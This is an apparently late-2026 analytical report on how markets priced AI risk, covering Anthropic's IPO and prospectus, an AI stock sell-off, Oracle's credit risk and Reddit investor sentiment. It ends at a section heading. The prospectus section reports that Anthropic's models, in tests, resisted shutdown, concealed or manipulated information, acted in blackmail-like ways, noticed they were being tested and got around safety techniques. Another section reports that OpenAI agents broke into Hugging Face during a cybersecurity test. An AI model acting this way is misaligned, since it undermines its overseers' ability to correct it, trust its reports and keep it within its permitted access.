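Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares in the summer of 2026, so researchers cannot directly measure how much a safety incident cost their owners. They can study listed companies that own part of a lab, but the effect on those companies' shares is much smaller. Suppose a company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a lab worth $1 trillion. The stake is about 8 percent of the company's value, so an incident that destroys a tenth of the lab's value lowers the company's share price by about 0.8 percent. If those shares normally move by 1.5 percent a day relative to the market, the lab would have to lose more than a third of its value before the fall in the company's share price clearly stood out.

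Three events in 2026 would have made good tests of whether markets price AI risk, but no one appears to have published estimates of abnormal returns for any of them.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company returned them to the market on 1 July, according to an October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare. The order was a clear example of legal and safety risk, since it took away a company's best products for almost three weeks. But it is unclear whether the order should have been expected to help or hurt other companies. Google, for instance, invests in Anthropic and also competes with it, so the order hurt one of its assets and helped another. Chip companies might have feared similar orders against all their customers, or might have expected Anthropic's customers to move to rival labs that use the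 same chips.

The order did no obvious lasting damage to Anthropic's valuation. Private investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was valued at about $1.5 trillion in the November share sale, 55 percent more. But six months is too long a window to isolate the effect of the order, and the valuation might have risen more without it.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face is not listed either. There is also no single date from which to measure the market's reaction, because investors learned about the break-in in stages, and METR published its investigation only in August. Other news, including the release of Kimi K3, was also moving AI shares at the time. A basket of AI shares would be a poor measure of the reaction anyway, since a frightening hack may hurt labs but bring customers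 to security firms.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The whole market was falling that week, so a loss of about one percent at Microsoft or SoftBank could have had many causes. Two days later, Anthropic sold its shares for more than planned. The buyers evidently did not expect the suit to ruin the industry, though they may have thought that trouble at OpenAI would send customers to Anthropic.

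Prediction markets provided one substitute for a share price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used them to estimate that Anthropic's value fell about 4 percent in October on news of slower revenue growth. The same contracts could in principle measure how a safety incident affects that value, if enough people trade them and the incident has a clear date. Anthropic's own shares will eventually provide a better measure, but an event study that estimates normal returns from 120 trading days would not have enough data until about May 2027.

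### Ninety-three pages of risks

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. Ninety-three of its 335 pages, or 28 percent, concern risk, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The prospectus for SpaceX, which sold shares in June, had 38 pages on risk out of more than 250. A September draft of Anthropic's prospectus had roughly 80 pages on risk out of 261, and 48 describing the business.

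The comparison with SpaceX is suggestive, but only part of SpaceX's business is AI. Page counts are also a crude measure of danger, because many of Anthropic's pages concern ordinary problems such as keeping key staff, getting enough computing power and overcoming local opposition to data centres. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger. He objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most AI alignment problems as prosaic.

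The sentence about catastrophe supports his complaint. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" by people inside and outside the company that sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and that the risk is greatest if people misuse or weaponise AI or give it a high degree of autonomy. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that this falls short of predicting that Anthropic's models will end humanity. The sentence includes no probability, so an investor could not use it to adjust a valuation.

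Anthropic is more specific about what its models have already done. In tests, they have tried to resist shutdown, concealed or manipulated information, and behaved in ways that resembled blackmail. They sometimes appear to detect that they are being tested, which limits what a test can show about their safety. They have also become better at getting around some safety techniques. According to Nolan, Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could weaken the work meant to detect misalignment.

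Anthropic wrote that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical, biological or other weapons. It conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A disaster could cost more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could pay.

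Such events would most easily affect a share price through regulation. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any leading lab could turn the public against the industry and bring sweeping new rules, even if Anthropic's own models had not caused it. Its dispute with the Department of War was also unresolved. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but in September an appeals panel upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation as a political risk.

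Safety measures are a commercial risk as well. Anthropic told investors that it is unclear what return its safety spending will bring, and that it has to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. The prospectus does not give a figure for safety spending, but the company had disclosed earlier that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that it has to keep releasing them to stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. That is much more reassuring for a shareholder who feared that the company might stop on its own than for someone who worries about the race to develop AI.

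Buyers of the shares have little power to change any of this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a single special share held by a company that the founders organised carries 50.1 percent of the votes, so public shareholders could not outvote it even if they all wanted more caution, or less.

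### The share sale

Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). On 18 November it set the price at $83 for 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that this came to a record $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX in June. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion, according to final figures Anthropic (2026) published two days later.

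Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the same price. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Most of them make chips or equipment that Anthropic needs, so they can benefit from its spending even if its shares do badly. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence than purchases by an investor who expects to gain only from the shares.

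Anthropic shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell to about $97 within half an hour or so and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). People who had bought in the offering were up 17 percent, a paper gain of about $16 billion on 1.127 billion shares, while those who bought at the opening price were down 13 percent. Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3 percent that day and US share indexes reached their lowest levels in seven months.

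*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower valuation than the $1.5 trillion reported the day before, although the share price had risen. The $1.5 trillion figure is fully diluted, so it also counts shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to staff. The $1.3 trillion figure appears to count only existing shares.

Anthropic's first-day gain is evidence of strong demand at $83, but it does not measure investors' reaction to the risks they had read about. Banks commonly price new shares low enough to be sure of selling them all, so a first-day jump is normal. The gain is also not an abnormal return in the usual sense, because Anthropic had no trading history from which to estimate a beta and nothing in particular happened to the company between the evening of the 18th and the following afternoon.

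### What a buyer at $83 may have believed

The sale is weaker evidence than it seems that investors read a warning of extinction and were unconcerned. Headlines encouraged that conclusion, and in September, before the prospectus was public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already offered a set of joke risk factors.

American securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. A company may be sued if it leaves out a serious risk that later materialises, but it loses very little by warning of something that never happens. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include remote possibilities, and experienced investors know this. Anthropic had a stronger reason than most, because its chief executive and several of its researchers had publicly given probabilities of disaster. A shareholder could later have quoted those estimates in court if the company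 had omitted the subject.

The State of AI, a small news site, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same law. It argues that for years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence, and that doing so helped distinguish it from competitors. Management is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus, so the site thinks the warning deserves more weight than a blog post. That seems right as evidence that Anthropic considers the risk real, but the warning is weaker evidence of how large the risk is, because the same sentence would protect the company equally well whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in four.

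The warnings were also old. In 2023, Amodei signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it was deeply unclear whether humanity's institutions were mature enough for the power AI would bring. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares in November had had years to learn what the company thought. Under the efficient market hypothesis, repeating that opinion in a new document should not move the price, and one would expect a strong sale whether investors had long ago accepted the danger or dismissed it.

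A buyer who saw a 25 percent chance of extinction could still pay $83 for a share if they thought it would be worth about $111 should people survive. The first day of trading shows how little can be inferred about such beliefs from the price. If the value given survival stayed at $111, a rise to $97.17 would mean that buyers' estimate of the chance of extinction had fallen from 25 to about 12 percent overnight. A small change in Anthropic's expected profits, or enthusiasm for a famous company, is a much better explanation.

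The price also reflects the views of the people who wanted the shares. The public offering covered roughly 8 percent of Anthropic's shares, so the company needed only enough optimistic buyers for that fraction. Investors who thought the warnings made the company worthless, or immoral to own, stayed away, which lowered the price only by reducing demand. They could not easily short the shares either, because shares are often hard to borrow just after a company lists.

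Existing shareholders' sales in the offering are hard to interpret for a similar reason. They sold just 23.6 million shares, worth about $2 billion. This small number is weak evidence of what they believe, because companies that list usually stop their staff and early investors from selling for several months. Employees who see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade might be expected to sell some shares and enjoy the money, so sales after any such restriction ends would be more informative. Even then, many people with most of their wealth in one company sell some shares whatever they think of its technology.

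Political risk was easier to see in November, and shareholders would be alive to bear any losses from it. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before they became entangled with public capital markets. David Sacks, an investor who favours faster AI development, had demanded in September that the sale be paused until someone investigated the departing researcher's claims. Buyers at $83 apparently judged that neither Congress nor the administration would seriously harm the company, or that its growth would more than make up for any harm.

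Anthropic's share price would not reflect all the harm from an AI disaster, because shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. If there is a 2 percent chance of a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage and bankrupts Anthropic, the expected damage is $100 billion. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss is only $30 billion, or about $1.66 on an $83 share. The victims, their insurers or taxpayers would bear the rest. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would bear more of the damage, since some of those companies would be among the victims, but this additional loss would come from a fall in the whole market rather than in Anthropic's share price.

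## Commercial disappointment and debt in the late 2026 sell-off

In late 2026, investors worried more about commercial risk than about an AI disaster. Commercial risk is the possibility that AI works but earns too little to repay what companies have spent on it. The S&P 500 fell more than 10 percent between its record close on 6 October and 20 November. Many AI companies had borrowed heavily by then, so lenders' prices provide evidence about this risk that share prices alone do not.

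### From one lab's revenue to its lenders

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. According to Xinhua, that was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's fourth-quarter target. This implies the target was about $62 billion. Few companies have $50 billion in annual revenue, but OpenAI's suppliers had already spent money expecting its revenue to keep growing quickly.

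Oracle is the most exposed of them. It signed a $300 billion data-centre deal with OpenAI in 2025, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. Paying for this over five years would cost OpenAI $60 billion a year, more than its current revenue. About half of Oracle's future revenue depends on OpenAI, according to Cailian Press's *Are there "signs of panic" in the AI credit market?* (2026), a Chinese report.

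CFi's *Oracle's AI cash burn sets off a debt alarm* (2026), also in Chinese, puts Oracle's debt at $125.3 billion and its commitments to lease data centres that are not yet in use at another $288 billion. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on buildings and equipment in one quarter, $5.4 billion more than its operations brought in. If OpenAI needs less computing power than planned, Oracle can order fewer chips, which would reduce Nvidia's and AMD's revenue, but it would still owe rent on the data centres and interest on its debt.

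The risk is greater for "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow to build data centres and rent out the computing power. Suppose a neocloud builds a $10 billion data centre and borrows $8 billion of that at 8.3 percent. Each year it pays $0.66 billion in interest and $0.5 billion for power and staff, and sets aside $2.5 billion to replace worn-out equipment. If customers pay $4 billion a year, the owners earn $0.34 billion. If customers pay 10 percent less, the owners lose $0.06 billion, even though the AI works as well as before.

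Chip makers also finance some of their own customers. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies, quoted in Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026), calls Nvidia the "financier-in-chief" of the AI industry. Investors feared that Nvidia would stop backing neoclouds, which would then buy fewer of its chips. Wood said that ending this support would also make computing cheaper for everyone else, because the most speculative buyers would drop out.

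A shortfall at one lab does not necessarily mean a shortfall across AI. OpenAI's customers may have moved to Anthropic, which would need more computing power to serve them. Nvidia would be fine, since it can sell to either lab's suppliers, but the shift would do little to help Oracle, whose largest contract is with OpenAI. Anthropic also has spending commitments totaling $900.9 billion, about half of it due over the next five years, or roughly $90 billion a year.

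### Five weeks of selling

Investors' worries built up in stages. Rennison (2026) writes in the New York Times article *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify* that they began with doubts about whether future profits would justify spending so much borrowed money. In the US midterm elections on 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters approved ballot measures to limit data centre construction.

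NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reports that share indexes rose the next day because investors were relieved to have a clear result. But some investors were already selling CoreWeave. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, reported on 5 November that its shares were down 9 percent that day and 18 percent over two days, so they must have lost about 10 percent the day before, while the indexes were rising.

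On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, its worst day since April 2025, according to AFP's *Tech stocks suffer bloodbath as US midterms fuel AI fears* (2026). During the day's trading Nvidia was down 9 percent, AMD 15 percent and CoreWeave 12 percent, while Amazon and Alphabet were down only 2 to 2.5 percent, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 percent of the data-centre capacity planned for 2028 at risk.

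CoreWeave's shares fell more than most, even though it already owns data centres. Those should become more valuable if voters block new ones, because computing power will be scarcer. The company's shareholders were evidently paying for future growth, which requires new sites and new loans.

On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, but he was back by early December. Nvidia then reported very high profits, and Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading, but neither helped the market for long.

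On Friday 20 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3 percent to 22,618, erasing its gains for the year, and the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent, according to CBS News' *6 reasons stocks are falling, and what you should do about it*. It was the S&P 500's seventh straight daily loss. Nvidia lost 14 percent, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026), and Anthropic lost 9.1 percent but stayed above its offer price.

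News reports that day mentioned slower data-centre construction, higher borrowing costs and Huang's departure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, adds that President Trump had threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. That threat mattered more than it would have a month earlier because, after the election, Meta's president had said that every large cloud company was considering building outside the United States. The tax would therefore penalise their main way of avoiding local opposition.

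Shares then recovered some of their losses but fell again on Friday 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite by 2.4 percent, the S&P 500 by 1.5 percent and Nvidia by 7.8 percent. Journalists disagreed about the main cause. Kiplinger led with OpenAI's flat revenue, while The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) led with a report that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late.

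Judging by the prices, both mattered, but for different companies. Oracle lost 9.5 percent, Nebius 11.5 percent and CoreWeave 12.2 percent, while Anthropic gained 4.1 percent. Nvidia's late filing does not explain why OpenAI's competitor rose and OpenAI's supplier fell. Nvidia's loss probably had more to do with the filing and a Senate hearing the day before, where senators questioned Huang about the suspected diversion of the company's chips. If Nvidia makes up a tenth of the Nasdaq Composite, its fall accounts for about 0.8 of the 2.4 percentage points the index lost.

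Even after that day, the Nasdaq Composite was about 7 percent above its level on 20 November, and all three main US indexes had risen for a second week.

### Interest rates, oil and jobs

Higher interest rates probably also explain some of the fall in AI shares in mid-November. The ten-year real yield jumped by 0.28 percentage points in the week to 13 November. If all long-term rates rise by that much, a profit due in twenty years loses about 5 percent of its present value, and one due in five years loses about 1.4 percent. Higher rates also make it more expensive for neoclouds to borrow. But the ten-year real yield was no higher on 2 December than on 13 November, so rates are a weaker explanation for what happened after the 13th.

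Oil is an even weaker explanation for the sell-off. Brent crude cost $103.32 a barrel on 3 November, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026), and $91.63 on 4 December. Cheaper oil should have helped most companies, yet the S&P 500 fell about 3.6 percent over the same period.

Figures released on 4 December showed that the American economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 85,000. Weak employment can hurt shares by reducing spending, or help them by making interest-rate rises less likely. Traders did cut the number of rises they expected in 2027 from three to two, and the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.08 to 5.02 percent. The technology sector lost more than 3.8 percent, while health care and most shares outside technology held up better. Fear of a recession would have hit companies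 of all kinds.

AI was therefore clearly the main cause on 4 December and probably on 5 November. The causes are harder to separate on 20 November, when the Dow Jones index, which contains fewer technology companies, also fell 1.9 percent.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England warned on 26 November that problems in AI financing could spread. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes that financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the year before. That is about 8 percent of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings.

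Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. The Bank put their total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion, including some that do not appear as debt in their accounts. For example, a separate company may borrow to build a data centre while a cloud company signs a long lease or guarantees the loan. An investor who looks only at the cloud company's debt will underestimate what it has to pay if demand is weaker than expected.

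The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had warned earlier in the month that profits might arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Late profits can ruin a company that has borrowed, because it must repay its debts on schedule. Oracle, for example, has bonds to repay in 2031, even if AI doesn't pay off until 2032, a delay that a shareholder could wait out.

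The Bank found that some hedge funds had worsened the fall in share prices by selling to reduce their borrowing, but that effects on other markets were limited as of late November. It warned that in a more severe shock, such funds might have to sell government bonds as well.

### What lenders charge for the risk

The clearest price of commercial risk comes from credit default swaps. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower fails to pay. Newtalk's *Has AI's cash burn caused a crisis?* (2026), a Taiwanese article, explains how to convert the premium into a probability. Lenders usually assume that they would recover about 40 percent of their money after a default, so they would lose 60 percent, and

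yearly chance of default ≈ premium / 0.6

On 8 October, five-year insurance against an Oracle default cost 261 basis points a year, or $261,000 for $10 million of debt. That price implies a default chance of about 4.35 percent a year, or 20 percent over five years.

The price of Oracle's credit default swaps had already reached a record in July, according to Zhao in *Oracle's default swap, an AI bellwether, reaches a record*. East Money's *Oracle's five-year credit default swap rises 17 basis points* (2026) reported that it had risen to 356 basis points by 25 November, and BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reported 385 on 4 December. The table applies the same formula to each date.

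| Date in 2026 | Premium (basis points) | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 198 | 15 percent |
| 8 October | 261 | 20 percent |
| 25 November | 356 | 26 percent |
| 4 December | 385 | 27 percent |

These figures reflect more than the expected chance that Oracle will default. Sellers of insurance want extra compensation because Oracle is most likely to default when many other AI investments are failing too. Banks that have lent to other data-centre projects also buy insurance on Oracle to protect themselves against an AI bust, which raises the price. If a third of the December premium reflects such effects, the implied chance of default falls to about 19 percent.

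Investors also judge Oracle's risk by the spread on its bonds, which is the difference between their yield and that of a government bond of similar length. On 4 December Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47 percent. Two-year Treasuries yielded 4.8 percent and ten-year ones 5.02, so the spread was roughly 3.6 percentage points, close to the price of the insurance. S&P Global rates Oracle one step above "junk", the grade for risky borrowers. Many funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds, so another downgrade could force them to sell.

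Other AI borrowers were also paying more. The price of insurance on CoreWeave's debt reached a record on 5 November. SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, had to raise the yield on a $32 billion debt sale to 8.3 percent, the same rate as in the data-centre example.

Protection against a general crash also became more expensive. The VIX, which is calculated from S&P 500 option prices, measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move over the next month, expressed as a yearly figure. It passed 30 on 20 November for the first time since March. By a standard option formula, a one-month put that pays if the S&P 500 falls more than 10 percent costs about 7 cents per $100 of shares when the VIX is at 20, and about 45 cents when it is at 30. But the VIX is much less specific to AI than the price of insuring Oracle's debt.

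### Careful pricing or a bubble

These prices could mean that investors were weighing commercial risk sensibly as evidence came in, or that there had been a bubble, in which investors paid more than any reasonable forecast of profits could justify and noticed too late.

The best evidence that markets priced risk sensibly is that lenders were worried about Oracle more than six months before shares peaked. The premium for insuring its debt had reached 198 basis points in March, and it rose further as Oracle's position worsened. Investors also distinguished between companies. On 5 November they sold indebted neoclouds much more heavily than Alphabet, which can pay for far more of its own spending, and on 4 December they bought Anthropic while selling Oracle.

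A small change of opinion can cause a large fall in a share price. Suppose a company's price is D / (r − g), where D is next year's dividend, r is the discount rate and g is the expected growth rate of dividends. If r − g rises from 3 percent to 3.5 percent, the price falls by 14 percent, as much as Nvidia lost on 20 November. News that data centres will be slower to build could reasonably have lowered expected growth by half a percentage point.

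The first argument for a bubble is that investors already knew much about the risks before share prices peaked. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England warned that about half of the planned AI investment would need outside finance, mostly debt, and that a fall in share prices could lead to losses on those loans. It noted that lenders were still charging unusually little for risk. The OpenAI contract was also public by then. Yet the Nasdaq Composite set its record on 6 October 2026, about three months after S&P Global downgraded Oracle.

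The reaction to the election is also hard to reconcile with the efficient market hypothesis. Voters had rejected data centres by the morning of 4 November, but the Nasdaq Composite did not collapse until the 5th. Investors may have learned something from executives' and analysts' comments in between, but that can hardly account for a loss of more than $2 trillion. As with DeepSeek, many investors seem to have reacted late to public information.

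The selling on 20 November looks least like careful pricing. Benedicte Lowe of BNP Paribas called it "panic selling", and Wood thought investors feared a peak in AI spending without compelling evidence of one. Hedge funds that have to repay loans must sell even if they think shares are cheap, so some of the fall may not have reflected anyone's opinion of AI.

Lenders seem to have priced Oracle's risk fairly early, while shareholders in AI companies generally responded late and then sold quickly. This is uncertain, because well-founded fear and a collapsing bubble can produce very similar prices for a few weeks.

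Researchers could learn more from option prices in September, before the decline. If investors already took the risk of a bust seriously, puts on companies such as CoreWeave should have been expensive compared with puts on Alphabet. If they were cheap by that comparison, investors had probably not considered how severe a bust could be.

Average returns over several years would also help. In an efficient market, risky shares should fall most when bad news arrives but still earn their owners a fair return over good and bad periods together. So even if the most indebted AI companies fell furthest in November, that alone would not show that investors had overpaid for them. But if indebted AI companies did worse than others on average, even though everyone could see their debts, investors must have been paying too much.

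After the election Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology, expected that at least 10 percent of planned American data centres would never be built, though he still thought large technology companies would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. If chip makers lose a tenth of their future sales, their profits will probably fall by more than a tenth, because many of their costs are fixed. So the falls of around 14 percent in AMD and Micron shares on 5 November were not absurd. If orders for 2028 hold up, investors will have overreacted that day, although they may still have been right to worry.

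Evidence from defaults will arrive last. Oracle may avoid default even if its chance of default really was 27 percent, so its outcome alone can't show whether the insurance was priced correctly. If forty AI borrowers had default insurance as expensive as Oracle's was in December, that price would imply about eleven defaults within five years. Somewhat fewer would be normal, because the premium includes compensation for risk, but twenty or more would suggest that even the worried lenders had charged too little.

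## What retail investors say about AI, and how good the discussion is

In November 2026, hedge funds were cutting their risk while retail investors bought large amounts of Nvidia shares. Retail investors' share of US stock trading rose from 10 percent in 2010 to nearly 25 percent during the pandemic, and was 17 percent in early 2026, according to *When the crowd speaks*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Wagner and Metzler.

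Many retail investors also explain their reasons in public, so researchers can read them instead of guessing at them from prices. But someone who posts nonsense about Nvidia under a pseudonym may lose only a few upvotes, so people have less reason to be careful when they post than when they invest their own money.

### The forums and their users

Reddit has the largest forums. The table gives their membership in April 2026.

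| Forum | Members (millions) | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| r/wallstreetbets | 19.9 | Risky trades, options, memes |
| r/stocks | 9.2 | Company news, earnings, valuation |
| r/StockMarket | 4.0 | Market commentary, trading ideas |
| r/investing | 3.3 | Long-term investing, portfolios |
| r/options | 1.4 | Options trading |

These figures exaggerate how many people take part. On the median day since 2015, r/wallstreetbets users wrote 263 posts. Half of all posts got at most one comment, but the average was 34, so most comments were on a small number of popular posts.

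The rules also affect who gets heard. Wagner and Metzler found from their own attempts that r/wallstreetbets requires users to have 50 points of "karma", earned from other people's upvotes, before they can comment, and 100 before they can post. An AI engineer who opened an account to correct a mistake about a new model would have to earn karma first. Automatic filters delete extreme insults and anything about cryptocurrency.

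About 65 percent of American Reddit users are between 18 and 39, and 63 percent are men. The people who answer the American Association of Individual Investors' weekly survey are over 60 on average. Earlier research suggests that Reddit's investors prefer trades that resemble lottery tickets. The forums are therefore a reasonable guide to the views of younger, more speculative investors, but a poor guide to those of most shareholders.

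StockTwits users write short messages, each tagged with a company's ticker symbol, and can label them "bullish" or "bearish". Messages were limited to 140 characters until May 2019, when the limit rose to 1,000. Seeking Alpha publishes much longer articles by investors, with comments underneath.

### Five tests of quality

Suppose someone had posted on 27 January 2025 that DeepSeek had built a model as good as OpenAI's for less than $6 million, and that Nvidia's customers would therefore need far fewer chips. A reader could judge that post in at least five ways.

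The simplest way to judge the discussion is to check whether it is accurate about the technology. The post is half right. DeepSeek's R1 model was nearly as good as the post implies, but the company's cost figure left out spending on earlier research.

DeepSeek itself had stated that exclusion, so anyone who had read the company's own account would have known about it, though people who had read only headlines probably would not.

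A good post also distinguishes what a model can do from what a company will earn. Cheap models reduce Nvidia's sales only if people do not use AI much more once it is cheap, and the imaginary post leaves out that condition.

Attention to losses means saying what could go wrong. For example, someone who shorted Nvidia because of this argument risked losing a great deal of money if demand kept growing, and it did.

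Finally, one can ask whether posts predict returns. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 percent the next day, so this one would have done badly.

The tests can easily give different results. A post may describe a new model accurately and still lose money for readers who trade on it, because other investors already knew what it says. Someone who knows nothing about AI can profit by buying whatever fell yesterday. Researchers have mostly studied returns, which are the easiest of the five to measure but the least informative about whether people understand AI.

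### What Reddit sentiment predicts

Wagner and Metzler collected 8.49 million posts from 14 Reddit forums on investing, cryptocurrency, economics and commodities, covering January 2015 to April 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to label each post positive, negative or neutral. They then removed posts unrelated to finance and posts with low-confidence labels, which left about 4.2 million.

To check the labels, the researchers ran the model ten more times on 73,669 posts. It repeated its original sentiment label 89 percent of the time and swapped positive for negative in about 0.5 percent of comparisons. The labels are therefore stable, but a model can consistently mislabel the same joke. The only check against human judgement was the researchers' own reading of a small number of posts.

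Popular posts count for more in their indicator. Each post has the weight

weight = ln(1 + score) + ln(1 + comments)

where the score is upvotes minus downvotes. A post with one upvote and one comment has a weight of about 1.4, and one with 100 upvotes and 50 comments has a weight of 8.5. This measures attention, which is different from quality. If forty people reply that a post about DeepSeek is wrong, their replies increase its weight, and the indicator ignores what they wrote because Wagner and Metzler left out the text of comments.

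They then added up the weights of each day's positive posts and calculated how many standard deviations the total was above or below its average over the previous year. They did the same for negative posts and subtracted the second number from the first. If positive posts are one standard deviation above average and negative posts are half a standard deviation below, sentiment is 1.5.

Finally, they tested whether sentiment helps predict the next day's prices, after allowing for the previous week's prices, market volatility and the day of the week. The estimates are in standard deviations of the price per one-point rise in sentiment.

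| Prices | Period | Effect of the previous day's sentiment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 2016 to April 2026 | 0.0204 | below 0.001 |
| 41 AI-related shares | 2023 to April 2026 | 0.0122 | 0.105 |
| Bitcoin | 2016 to April 2026 | 0.0117 | 0.012 |

Sentiment on r/wallstreetbets has a real but small effect on the S&P 500. Its standard deviation is about 1.2. If the index's standard deviation over a year is 5 percent of its level, an unusually cheerful day on the forum is followed by a rise of roughly 0.12 percent.

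The link is strongest when shares are falling. Between a market peak and the following low, the estimate is 0.0375, compared with 0.0109 at other times. Perhaps frightened retail investors sell the day after they write frightened posts. But a trader could not have used this result directly, because nobody knows during a fall when the low will come. The S&P 500 result is also no longer statistically significant when Wagner and Metzler compare each day with the previous two years instead of one. They found no effect of sentiment on the amount of trading.

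### Sentiment about AI shares

Wagner and Metzler's model had to put every post into one of nine categories, none of which was AI: equities, funds, options, cryptocurrency, commodities, the wider economy, geopolitics, tariffs and other. The share of posts about tariffs visibly jumped when President Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, but a similar jump in posts about AI could not be seen from these categories. A post from someone who feared that AI would ruin software companies and a post from someone who liked Nvidia's latest results would probably both count under equities.

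The closest substitute is the table's row on AI-related shares, which uses posts that mention any of 41 companies. Its p-value of 0.105 means that chance could explain the result. But this is weak evidence that no effect exists, because the test covers only 746 days, compared with 2,307 for the S&P 500. An estimate of the same size over 2,307 days would have been clearly significant. A simpler test that did not allow for volatility found some sign that sentiment about these shares predicts their prices.

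The list of companies is also broad. It includes Nvidia and Microsoft, but also Apple, Tesla, eight electricity companies and Johnson Controls, which makes heating and cooling equipment. Tesla is among the companies Reddit's investors discuss most, so many of these posts must be about car sales rather than AI.

Sentiment about the 41 companies closely follows their share prices, with a jump around the release of ChatGPT. Investors may be responding to the same news as the market, or they may feel better about AI because their shares have gone up. The second would be a bad sign for the quality of the discussion, because people would worry least when prices were highest. Option prices in 2026 also suggest this pattern. *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* (Kawa, 2026) quotes the strategist John Marshall, who compares the prices of options that pay when a share rises with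 those that pay when it falls. By that measure, short-term retail investors were more optimistic from mid-August to mid-October than at almost any other time in 13 years. The S&P 500 peaked during that period, on 6 October.

There are other signs that the forums pay less attention to losses than to gains. The posts that Wagner and Metzler classified more than once came from December 2018 and December 2025. About 36 percent were positive and 19 percent negative, although share prices fell sharply in December 2018. In *Predicting stock prices with ChatGPT-annotated Reddit sentiment*, Kmak, Chmurzyński and colleagues (2025) found so few negative posts on r/wallstreetbets in early 2021 that they had ChatGPT invent more to train their classifier.

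Users do write about losses. Screenshots of ruined accounts are popular entertainment on r/wallstreetbets, but Wagner and Metzler did not analyse images. Posting a screenshot of a past loss is also quite different from warning about possible future losses.

Kmak and colleagues studied about 7 million posts and comments from the first three months of 2021, when r/wallstreetbets users helped drive up the share price of the video-game retailer GameStop. The price had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of comments about GameStop, but only between −0.03 and 0.23 with three measures of sentiment. This was one extraordinary episode, and the influence ran both ways, since a soaring price also makes people comment. The finding is still a reason to doubt that a busy AI forum is well informed.

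### Fundamentals and charts on StockTwits

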